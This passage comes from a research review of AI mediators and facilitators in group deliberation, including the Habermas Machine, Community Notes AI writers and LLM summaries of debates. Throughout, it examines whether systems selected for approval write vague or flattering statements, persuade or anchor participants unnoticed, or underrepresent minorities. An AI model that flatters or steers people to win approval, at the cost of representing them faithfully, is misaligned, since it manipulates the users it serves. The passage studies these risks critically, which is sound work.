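"Unanimous" means that everybody at least somewhat agreed. The 40.8 percent looks less impressive given that a prompted model without this training reached 33.8 percent. Fine-tuning for quality did not increase unanimity. Re-ranking added about nine percentage points, though the uncertainty ranges with and without it overlap slightly.

A preference for vagueness would probably show up in those nine points, because a statement that rules nothing out is a good way to get everyone to somewhat agree. But a well-judged compromise would have the same effect, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

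### Tailored statements that still left people out

A better test of vagueness uses the statements for which the system silently left out one or two of the five opinions. People whose opinions it left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions it used, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.73. If the statements were vague enough for anyone to accept, leaving out an opinion shouldn't have made this difference. Quality ratings from people whose opinions were left out were only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance.

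This half-point gap is the strongest evidence in the 2022 study that the mediator did not simply write empty statements. It probably understates how closely the statements followed the opinions, because a person who was left out would still find her view in the text if the rest of the group shared it. General flattery can't explain the gap either, since a compliment to the group should please everyone in it.

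However, the test compares two sets of ratings of the same text. Anything that pleases both sets of raters equally, such as a soothing tone or safe generalities, raises both averages but doesn't change the difference between them. So the statements contained something specific to their groups, but we don't know how much of the approval depended on it.

The few complete examples the team published suggest a different problem. In one, which the team picked at random from the divisive questions, five people discussed whether the government should subsidize house prices. One opposed any interference with prices. Another would support subsidies only if there was money left in the budget after priorities such as the National Health Service. The mediator's statement opens with the claim that "we" support subsidies, then repeats a third participant's opinion almost word for word, including a sentence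 that begins "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle."

That is specific, and even includes conditions, such as requiring recipients to be in work. But it is unfaithful because it replaces five people's opinions with one person's.

In another example, three people opposed a ban on smoking at home and one supported it. The full system's statement favoured a ban in public places but not in the home. The three opponents rated it 5, 7 and 7, and the supporter rated it 3. The statement left out protecting children, which two of the opponents had stressed. The fine-tuned generator's single draft had proposed a ban in homes with children, which was closer to a compromise. Its average rating was only 4, against 5.5 for the full system's statement, so in this case the clearer and more one-sided text won more approval.

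The speed-limit statement from the same paper also left out one person's conclusion. The published examples therefore give more reason to worry about omission than about blandness, though two or three examples can't show how often omission happens.

Bakker and colleagues had 375 people rate three machine statements alongside the opinions of the other three members of their group. The best-rated machine statement beat the best-rated opinion 65 percent of the time on familiar topics and 59.5 percent on unfamiliar ones. The people who wrote those opinions were stating their own views, not looking for agreement, so their opinions were fairly easy to beat. A machine that sometimes copies the group's most popular opinion and adds "we believe" to the front could do it.

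Bakker and colleagues don't know why people preferred the statements. One possibility they raise, which is relevant to the house-price example, is that people treat good writing as a reason to agree. If so, confident or authoritative participants may gain more influence over the result. Re-ranking would not correct this, because fluent opinions lead to fluent drafts, which the reward model has learned to score highly.

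Changing the aggregation rule, the obvious remedy, did not help the least satisfied member. The team ran the re-ranking step with three rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the product of the scores, which falls between the other two. The lowest-score rule was meant to protect the least satisfied member, but the only statistically significant difference was that the averaging rule did better for that member than the lowest-score rule.

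The researchers suspect that the averaging rule already helped dissenters so much that there was little left to gain. The reward model may also have been too poor at predicting who would object, or the sixteen drafts from one generator may have been too similar for the rule to matter. The experiment doesn't support the idea that adjusting the final vote count could make this system fairer.

### The comparison with human mediators

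The Habermas Machine's best-known result is that it outperformed human mediators. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The human mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. When participants saw one statement from each mediator, they preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

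The AI mediator modestly outperformed amateur human mediators. This comparison can't show how seeking approval affects a mediator, because the AI was trained to win approval and the humans could earn a bonus for it, which gave them the same incentive to be vague, flattering or persuasive. The right comparison would be with a mediator paid for accuracy.

The groups in this experiment wrote no critiques, so the result concerns only the machine's first attempt. Its statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the humans' statements, even though the team had tried to get the humans to write more. Length affected how people ranked and rated the statements, but the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after statistically controlling for it. If people reward length, that offers some protection against the short, bland statements that the developers fear in large groups, although a long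 statement can also be empty.

The team also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements, and their ratings are more useful than the 56 percent figure. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarizing.

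"More informative" is close to the opposite of vague, so this result counts against the critics, at least in small groups and relative to people who were also trying to win votes. The results on fairness are less encouraging, because the machine won more approval without any detectable gain or loss in how fairly it summarized views or included minorities. The experiment therefore doesn't show approval coming at the expense of representation, but it does show that approval can rise without a detectable improvement in representation.

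The article's one-page summary is more favorable, listing "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outside judges rated more highly. The detailed results support this only in the narrow sense that the machine's statements seemed less like one writer's own opinion.

Further experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, tested versions of the system with parts removed to see which parts mattered. Looking back in 2026, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the voting rule, contributed most to high endorsement. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning for quality had mattered more, at least on familiar topics. The reason for the change is unclear. But if the later result is right, the Habermas Machine's statements are popular mainly because of the step that selects for approval, which makes it more important to know what else that step selects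 for.

### Critique rounds as a remedy

In three separate cohorts in the main experiments, participants preferred the statement revised after the critique round to the original winner 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. These margins were larger than the AI mediator's margin over human mediators.

People might like a revised statement simply because they put effort into critiquing the draft. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 participants, who all wrote critiques. The machine then generated some new statements using the critiques and some without them. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher after the team controlled for length. This well-designed control shows that the content of the critiques improved the statements in participants' eyes.

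To find out whose critiques influenced the group statements, the team used a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that rejects the proposal ("No, I disagree. We should not raise taxes") to one that accepts it, and gave every opinion and group statement a position along this line. They then modelled each group statement's position as a weighted mix of the members' positions, and added up the weights of the members in the minority.

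If the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's are at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities this weight on average, which matched their average share of the divided groups, 29 percent. After the critique round, the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement in the example to 0.64.

This is overcorrection by the standard of proportionality, because the machine's first statements already gave minorities their share. The excess is uncertain, though, because the standard error is 0.03 and the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.42.

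But proportionality is only one reasonable standard. If a council wants to know how opinion divides, a weight of 0.36 is slightly inaccurate. If the group wants a text that everyone can sign, the comments of people who object to the first draft matter most, and a competent mediator would give them more than their share. The majority doesn't seem to have suffered much for it. Even if every minority member preferred the revision, roughly half of the majority must have preferred it too for the overall figure to reach 66 percent. If some minority members preferred the first statement, even more of the majority must have preferred the revision.

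The extra weight therefore looks like a sensible adjustment in a compromise, though it would be a small error in a report. But it gives people an incentive to complain, because those who learn that objections change the text can exaggerate theirs. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that repeat users may learn to manipulate the system.

A bigger problem with the measure is that a statement near the middle of the line might be a detailed compromise, an accurate description of both sides, or a way of avoiding the question. "Every road should have a suitable speed limit" neither accepts nor rejects lower limits, so it would presumably end up near the middle. The change from 0.71 to 0.64 is a move towards the middle, so the rise in minority weight could mean that the revisions included more of the minority's view or that they became vaguer. The outside judges can't settle this,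 because they rated statements from the human-mediator experiment, which had no critique round.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that several language models, when summarizing a thousand opinions at once, covered the opinions of self-described minorities less well than other people's. The study measured coverage, not position, so its results aren't directly comparable with the weights of 0.29 and 0.36. Still, it suggests that a mediator may not give minorities their share, and that a chance to object is worth having.

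Critiques should work best against omission. The opponent of house-price subsidies would have noticed at once that the statement left out his view. Critiques may also help against vagueness, if someone cares enough to point out that the statement has no substance. They are less promising against flattery, since few people complain about being flattered, and they can't do much about persuasion that goes unnoticed, because a person who has come to agree with a sentence has no reason to object to it.

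They also depend on the dissenters staying involved. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the revised statements changed only minor details of the first winning statement. The one participant who didn't move towards the majority had stopped taking part by then, for reasons the explainer doesn't give.

The social network X already uses a form of critique round. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers attach context to misleading posts, and AI now writes some of the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version in which contributors rate an AI-written note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can suggest revisions in their own words. A note needs at least five ratings before the system scores it. The main difference from mediation is that a note describes someone else's post,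 so raters can check it against outside sources. A group statement describes the raters themselves, and each participant is the best source on whether it represents her views accurately.

### Did the mediator change people's minds?

People's opinions moved during mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured this with a "group agreement" score, the gap between the shares of a group who agree and disagree with the original proposal. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person changing sides moves the score by 40. Across the three main cohorts the score rose by 5.9 to 9.3 points, about eight on average, which amounts to roughly one extra person joining the larger side for every five discussions.

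The proportion of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first cohort. Participants noticed some of this movement, reporting that they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent.

Asked what best expressed their current view, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in two thirds of rounds. Together with their answers about whether their view had changed, this means that in at least a quarter of rounds people said both that their view was the same and that the machine's text expressed it better than their own words did. The machine may simply write better than someone with five minutes and a text box, or people may have changed their views without noticing. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right in which case.

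To check whether people were just learning from one another, the team had 372 participants read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator. Group agreement didn't change, so reading a few opposing paragraphs wasn't enough to bring people together. The article's summary says these participants "directly exchanged views", which overstates what happened, because they never talked to each other.

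The experiment doesn't show which part of the mediation was enough to shift people's opinions. The mediated groups read polished prose instead of rough paragraphs, wrote critiques, voted, and saw a text written on behalf of the whole group. Any of these could have changed their views. A participant might change her mind because the statement contained a good argument, because writing a critique made her think harder, or because she inferred from a sentence beginning "we believe" that she was outnumbered. Only the last looks like conformity, and none requires the text to be manipulative.

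The direction of the movement suggests that conformity played some part. Among groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. If people changed sides at random, minorities would grow more often, because the majority has more people who could switch. So the pull towards the majority was stronger than it appears from these percentages. It might come from social pressure or from the majority having better arguments, and in a real deliberation it is often both.

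Tessler and colleagues also tested whether slanted statements caused the shifts. For each group, they counted the statements it saw that leaned towards the majority relative to the group's median opinion. Groups that saw more of these statements were not significantly more likely to move towards the majority.

That result is evidence against the specific worry that the machine steers groups by repeatedly showing them one side, but it is weak evidence against subtle persuasion in general. The position scores are noisy, accounting for about 41 percent of the variation in participants' own ratings, and noise makes a real link harder to detect. More importantly, the test measures a statement's position, not how it persuades. The earlier sentence about people who want children to get home safely could persuade readers whatever its position score.

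#### The virtual citizens' assembly

The same issue arises on a larger scale in the team's virtual citizens' assembly. Two hundred people, selected to resemble the UK population, met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the prison population, from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42 to 57 percent for encouraging national pride. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

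Groups that never met may move in the same direction because they found the same good reasons, as Habermas's theory would predict, or because the same AI wrote to all of them. The mix of topics doesn't fit a simple political slant, since programmes don't usually combine more national pride with fewer prisoners. Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people moved towards "agree" when the statements leaned that way, and found no link distinguishable from chance.

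The article's summary goes further and says the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", but the test doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The estimated effect was in the direction expected from bias, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that ordinary citizens' assemblies provide, so the machine's statements were the main new material participants read.

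Human mediators may have had much the same effect. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They take this as a sign that caucus mediation itself produces convergence, whoever writes the statements. That seems plausible, and it counts against the idea that the AI has unusual power over people. But the human mediators were working for a bonus that depended on approval, and the analysis included only rounds where they had won that approval. The result fits equally well with the view that any mediator who wins approval also moves opinions.

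The more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position followed the initial views of the others in their group. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The shift could also have caused the endorsement, since people who have moved towards the group will naturally like its statement more.

To test whether approval-seeking itself changes opinions, researchers would have to give some groups statements chosen for predicted approval and other groups statements chosen at random from the same generator, then compare how much opinions changed in each set of groups. The experiments that removed parts of the system don't allow this comparison, at least in the compulsory-voting session. The same participants saw statements from four versions of the system side by side, so the change in their opinions can't be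 attributed to any one version.

According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome. These reports make heavy-handed persuasion unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against subtle persuasion, which by definition doesn't feel like pressure.

### Newer systems and missing replications

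No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Habermas Machine experiments with human participants. Later papers, such as *Habermolt*, cite the machine's win over human mediators and build on that result. Nearly everything known about how people respond to these mediators therefore comes from overlapping groups of researchers at one company, using British participants and a language model that is now very old. The team preregistered its sample sizes and main analyses and has released the data, which makes the results more trustworthy.

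The closest thing to a replication comes from fact-checking. *Supernotes* (2024), which shares an author with the work on the DeepMind mediators, presents a system that drafts new notes from the existing Community Notes on a post and chooses among them using a simulated jury of raters. People found the chosen notes more helpful than a plain AI summary 61.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that choosing by predicted approval raises actual approval in a different setting. Participants also rated the notes higher than the best human-written note for coverage and context, but they judged these qualities themselves, so a pleasant style could have influenced all of the ratings.

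*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training AI note writers for X by reinforcement learning on the community's ratings. Re-ranking limits how far selection can change the text, and this training would remove that limit. As a partial safeguard, the proposal would reward notes for being stylistically novel or exploring a different angle, as well as for a high predicted score. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that by September 2026, community ratings were feeding into the training of X's own AI writer. AI writers had supported 86 percent growth in the notes that raters found helpful enough to show widely.

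That is approval-based selection on a far larger scale than in any mediation experiment. But the growth figure counts notes that won approval, so we can't tell from it whether they won it for good reasons.

Some recent developers have trained mediators on targets other than endorsement. The consensus generator in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is rewarded for matching the majority position and for preserving the statement's meaning when someone tries to tamper with the prompt. This avoids rewarding charm, but a system that must match the majority is poorly suited to representing everyone else.

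It is also unclear whether newer models need this training. In 2024 the DeepMind team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, to predict how participants would rank statements. It did better than chance but clearly worse than the much smaller reward model, which was trained on real rankings. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones. A strong model with a careful prompt might now write better statements than the Habermas Machine did, with or without an election.

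### Is endorsement the right goal?

Some critics think endorsement is the wrong goal, so better experiments of this kind wouldn't address their objection. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation is a social process in which people build trust and learn to respect their opponents. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments write alone and never meet. Sætra points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect one another better, and that without such measures we can't tell real engagement from an "illusion of consensus".

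Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the process relegates people to a secondary role, because they write opinions and rate texts while the machine combines their views. On this view, even a perfectly faithful statement would not replace working out a common position with other people, which is a large part of what makes deliberation democratic. Palomo Hernández also thinks the design puts too much emphasis on reaching agreement.

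Nyhan and Titiunik published a more general caution, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine paper. The point in its title also applies to group statements, because a text that everyone endorses changes nothing until someone with the power to act on it does so.

The replies to these objections are partly convincing. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may lose the benefits of meeting in person. However, it avoids some problems of live meetings, such as dominant speakers and pressure to say the acceptable thing. Nobody has compared the Habermas Machine with a good face-to-face discussion, so we don't know which format loses more. Even if the machine is a poor substitute for a citizens' assembly, it could still be useful for drafting a text for one.

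Tessler and colleagues reply to criticism of the emphasis on agreement by arguing that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. They say people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In 2026 they added that common ground can consist of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without believing it deeply, and that a list of agreements and disagreements would provide the agenda for a later meeting.

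This is an attractive goal, but the team trained the system to win personal agreement, which is slightly different. Someone who thinks a statement describes the disagreement accurately but dislikes half of what it describes has no clear way to rate it, and might give it a 6 for accuracy or a 3 for its content. The published examples from 2022 mostly state what "we believe", and the one on house prices doesn't mention any disagreement.

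The reply also creates a problem for defenders of endorsement, because if it is right, a high rating may partly reflect trust in the process. According to MINT Lab's (2025) summary, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Sætra similarly worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its text less critically.

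This would be fairly easy to test by showing people the same statement and telling some of them that a human mediator wrote it. If those people endorsed it less, part of the AI mediator's appeal would not come from how well it represented people's views.

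## Studies comparing participants' satisfaction with measured representation

The DeepMind experiments measured endorsement carefully but representation only in part, so they can't show how closely the two are related. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, expect the two to conflict at times, because people may prefer having their views confirmed to having them challenged, and may like a simple account better than an accurate one. Testing this requires separately measuring what participants thought of the process and what happened to their contributions. Several teams have measured one or both, though mostly with AI facilitators and summarizing models, not with AI mediators.

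### Dividing $7,200 among charities

The most direct comparison comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 879 people worked in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities from a list of nine, and each member privately divided a budget among them. The group then discussed the split in a five-minute text chat, and each member privately divided the budget again. The more closely a group agreed at the end, the more its split counted towards the real donations.

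In the larger experiment, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator and two rounds with one, in random order. Both facilitators used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mainly summarized the discussion. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, asked questions when it detected common failures, such as participants drifting off topic or agreeing without giving reasons. The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators, all given the same short prompt.

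In both experiments, facilitation had consistently positive effects on consensus, but they were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured gains in consensus by how much closer the three private splits were after the discussion than before. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI facilitators can't help groups agree, especially on questions more divisive than charity.

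At the end, participants clearly preferred having an AI facilitator. Those who preferred not to have one mostly said their group already agreed. People who said they cared how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32), so the preference for a facilitator didn't come mainly from people who didn't care about the result.

Many of those who liked the facilitators praised them for including everyone. Researchers counted 90 comments of this kind about the summarizing facilitator and 106 about the principles-based one. The measurements from the same rounds don't show any such improvement:

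| Measure (averages) | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

The differences in inequality are well within the margin of error. Parisi and colleagues call the result an "illusion of inclusion", which may be a little strong, because a facilitator could include a quiet person by drawing attention to her only suggestion, without her typing more. But then she should have felt more heard, and the ratings people gave straight after each round don't show this either.

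Whether the facilitators won approval depends on when and how the researchers asked. A developer would conclude that facilitation made no difference from ratings collected after each round, but that it succeeded if people were asked at the end to choose between rounds, so training on these two measures would produce quite different systems.

The smaller experiment suggests that participants may also have favoured facilitators that wrote more. They preferred the ones built on Gemini and on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, about five times as much as the three people together. They liked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 least, which wrote 226 words. Its groups typed slightly more than the others and gave slightly higher ratings for feeling heard (4.3, against 4.1 for the other two). The difference in ratings could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the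 preferred facilitators made people feel more included.

#### Where the money went

The facilitators changed some of the decisions even though they didn't measurably change how much people agreed. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing facilitator. Each round had three charities, so the average share was 33 percent, and a drop of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

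The effect was small in dollar terms. If every discussion had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund roughly $65 of the $6,281 given away in this experiment. The fund still received $838 across both experiments, slightly more than an equal ninth of the total. But losing a sixth of a typical share would be more worrying if a city council used the same kind of facilitator to discuss its budget.

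Parisi and colleagues did not set out to test for this, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had eighteen chances to find a difference. But the shift for the Global Fund for Women is probably real, because a result like it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, which is strong enough to survive a correction for eighteen comparisons.

Their proposed explanation comes from the transcripts, in which the facilitators often repeated splits that participants had suggested, including unusual ones. Suppose Ann and Ben each suggest giving a charity about 35 percent, and Cal suggests 10. In an ordinary chat, Cal's number might scroll out of sight. If the facilitator writes, "So far we have proposals of 35, 35 and 10 percent," Cal's number becomes one of three formal options, and the group may settle on a lower figure than it otherwise would. This would be an example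 of anchoring, in which people's judgments drift towards a number they have just seen, even if there is little reason for it.

The explanation also fits the tendency for shifts to be larger for charities on which people's splits varied more, since a facilitator would find more outlying proposals to repeat for those charities. However, the researchers didn't test it by having a facilitator repeat proposals in some groups and not in others. The explanation fits the summarizing facilitator better than the principles-based one, but the principles-based one moved the fund's share further.

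It is also unclear whether the shift misrepresents anyone. The principles-based facilitator most often stepped in because people had agreed without giving reasons, and a group that stops to give reasons may sensibly change its mind. Every participant recorded a private split before the discussion, so researchers could at least check whether facilitators moved groups further from their members' starting points or kept them closer.

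The mechanism matters for AI mediators because a group statement also restates what people said. The statement on house prices from the 2022 experiments presented one participant's wording as the whole group's view, which is a more extreme case of giving one proposal too much weight.

#### What the experiment says about approval

Parisi and colleagues gave their facilitators instructions but didn't train them on the groups' approval, although the underlying models had been through general training on user preferences, which can encourage sycophancy. The study therefore tests approval as a signal but can't show how a system trained on that signal would behave. The researchers expect that facilitators trained on group outcomes might behave differently.

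Approval was a poor signal because participants preferred facilitators that produced no measurable gain in agreement or equality, and their approval did not reveal that these facilitators were changing the allocations.

Parisi and colleagues warn that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the results. Higher trust and influence both occurred in facilitated rounds, but that doesn't show that approval rewards steering. If approval rewarded steering, the groups whose splits moved furthest should have liked their facilitator most, and the paper doesn't report such a link.

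### Groups with a correct answer to find

Nobody can say what the right split between animal welfare and eye surgery is, so it is hard to judge whether a facilitator improved the charity decisions. Psychologists avoid this problem with a hidden-profile task, in which a group must pick the best of several options but each member has only some of the facts. The best option becomes obvious only when the members combine their facts.

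Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision of this kind. Each of three candidates had ten attributes. All members could see four of them, and each member could see two more that the others could not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but the attributes each member could see favored a different candidate.

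The facilitator, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, had no access to the candidates' attributes. Whenever someone sent a message, it scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, or an argument against the option the group was settling on. It sent the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70 out of 100. Some groups had a shared facilitator that wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private one.

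Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate. With the shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5 percent), and with the private facilitators, also 26 of 46. For the two facilitator conditions combined, the true gain is between 7 and 41 percentage points by a standard calculation, so it is very likely real but its size is uncertain.

Some of the gain may come from more unanimous voting rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate. They shared only slightly more of the six private facts about the best candidate, averaging 2.3 with the shared facilitator and 1.9 with private ones, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Only the increase with the shared facilitator was statistically significant. A facilitator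 could therefore raise the number of correct groups by turning correct two-to-one votes into unanimous ones, even though the majority had already chosen the best candidate.

People gave decent ratings to a facilitator that helped them, but their ratings were a poor guide to how much it helped. They rated the shared facilitator above the private ones on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were significant, although the two kinds were equally accurate. Judging by the comments, one reason is that people disliked not knowing what the AI was telling the others. That objection seems reasonable, but it is separate from whether the group found the right candidate.

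Córdova and colleagues also asked all participants how well the discussion had flowed and whether the group had pooled its information and weighed the options. Unfacilitated groups were about as satisfied with their process as facilitated ones, even though they failed twice as often as they succeeded.

#### A larger experiment with no gain in accuracy

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026, first released in 2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues found much less benefit in a preregistered experiment with 1,475 participants in 281 groups. Five people in each group had ten minutes to decide which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as facilitator.

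The AI facilitator made discussions more inclusive. Groups with it mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of unfacilitated groups. It often addressed people by name and did so in every group, while about a quarter of the human facilitators never did. So the "illusion of inclusion" in the charity experiment doesn't occur with all AI facilitators.

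But the extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23 percent of groups with the AI facilitator and 31 percent of groups without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the facilitator's effect between a fall of 23 points and a rise of 6, so a gain as large as the 24 points in the hiring experiment is very unlikely.

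The groups mostly had the information they needed. If they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent of groups with the AI facilitator and 60 percent of groups without any facilitator would have picked the best city. They didn't weigh the facts that way, perhaps because each member's own facts had initially favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, members began with different favourites, so nobody had to overturn a shared first impression. The hiring facilitator was also a newer model than GPT-4o, which facilitated the city task. It argued against early agreement and chose when to speak, while GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds. Any of these differences might explain why only one experiment found a gain.

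Participants judged the facilitator's visible behavior accurately. They rated the AI higher than the human facilitators for drawing out and summarizing information, and it did draw out more information. They also found it more distracting, and its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans. But they felt equally productive and influential in all four conditions, and in every condition more than two thirds of the groups chose the wrong city or came close to choosing it.

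Participants also tended to choose the kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including none at all, when asked which they would want if they repeated the task. This tendency can't explain the preference in the charity experiment, where everyone tried all three versions. But it is a reason to be cautious about surveys of people who have used only one system, because part of their approval may come from familiarity.

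Something similar probably applies to group statements. A participant's rating should be much more informative about whether a statement mentions her own concern than about whether it treats the other members fairly. Most questions people would bring to an AI mediator also have no correct answer to check against, and Córdova and colleagues say it remains open whether their kind of facilitator would help with such questions.

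### Summaries that nobody voted on

Language models underrepresent minorities even in ordinary summaries, written with no vote and no reward for endorsement. So if a group statement underrepresents a minority, selection for approval may not be the cause.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested this with 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated one summary on its own and in comparison with a second.

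The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes were represented less well in the summaries than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on the question about tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. Second, the researchers used software to pick out opinions whose content was unusual compared with others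 on the same side or topic. Across all ten questions, the representation scores for these opinions were about 0.036 lower than for the rest. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was 0.001.

Because of how the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.036 is equivalent to just under a third of a point on the five-point scale that people used, and 0.08 is nearly two thirds of a point. The summaries served minorities noticeably less well, though they didn't ignore them, and all 18 models showed this tendency.

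The one important weakness in this evidence is that the automated judge may mark unusual opinions down even when a summary covers them properly. The random comparison shows that the gap doesn't arise just because minorities are small groups, but it doesn't rule out this error. The judge was trained on fewer examples of unusual opinions, and its scores correlate at only about 0.5 with individual people's ratings. That is far better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges, but it still leaves room for such errors.

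The 4,500 raters answered separately whether a summary reflected their perspective and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Ratings of endorsement usually combine these two questions. Separating them would be useful in future work on mediators, because researchers could look for participants who approve of a text that doesn't reflect their view. If many of a mediator's participants did so, that would be direct evidence that approval and representation had diverged. The benchmark itself can't provide this evidence, because the raters hadn't contributed to the summaries they rated.

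#### Who gets lost in a parliamentary debate

Debates in the European Parliament allow a stricter test, because a summary of a debate is supposed to say who argued what. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarize 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches, in several ways. They gave each summary to a different model, asked it to reconstruct what a particular politician had said, and compared the reconstruction with the real speech using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. If the summary left a speaker out, there was nothing to reconstruct. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and found 96 percent accurate.

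How well a summary represented someone depended a lot on when they had spoken. Models tended to underrepresent people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and the two smallest models often left them out completely. This bias was weakest in GPT-5. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no significant difference to the bias.

Changing the procedure did help. In the most elaborate version, the model first summarized each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the final summary. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, partly by giving less attention to the speakers who had previously received the most. According to the published estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, the expected score of someone speaking halfway through a debate rose from about 0.17 to 0.26,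 while that of someone speaking at the start fell from about 0.46 to 0.38.

Other biases remained. The summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translation, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. The Claude models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. With Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, a similar bias became visible only after the stepwise procedure reduced the effect of speaking order. In both cases, the summaries mainly left out more of what the disadvantaged parties said, and didn't invent more views for them.

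Speaking order seems to matter less for short contributions. The benchmark's researchers found no consistent effect of position in lists of up to 1,000 brief opinions. The 2022 DeepMind mediator also shuffles the opinions between drafts, which further protects against order effects.

#### Separating approval from other causes

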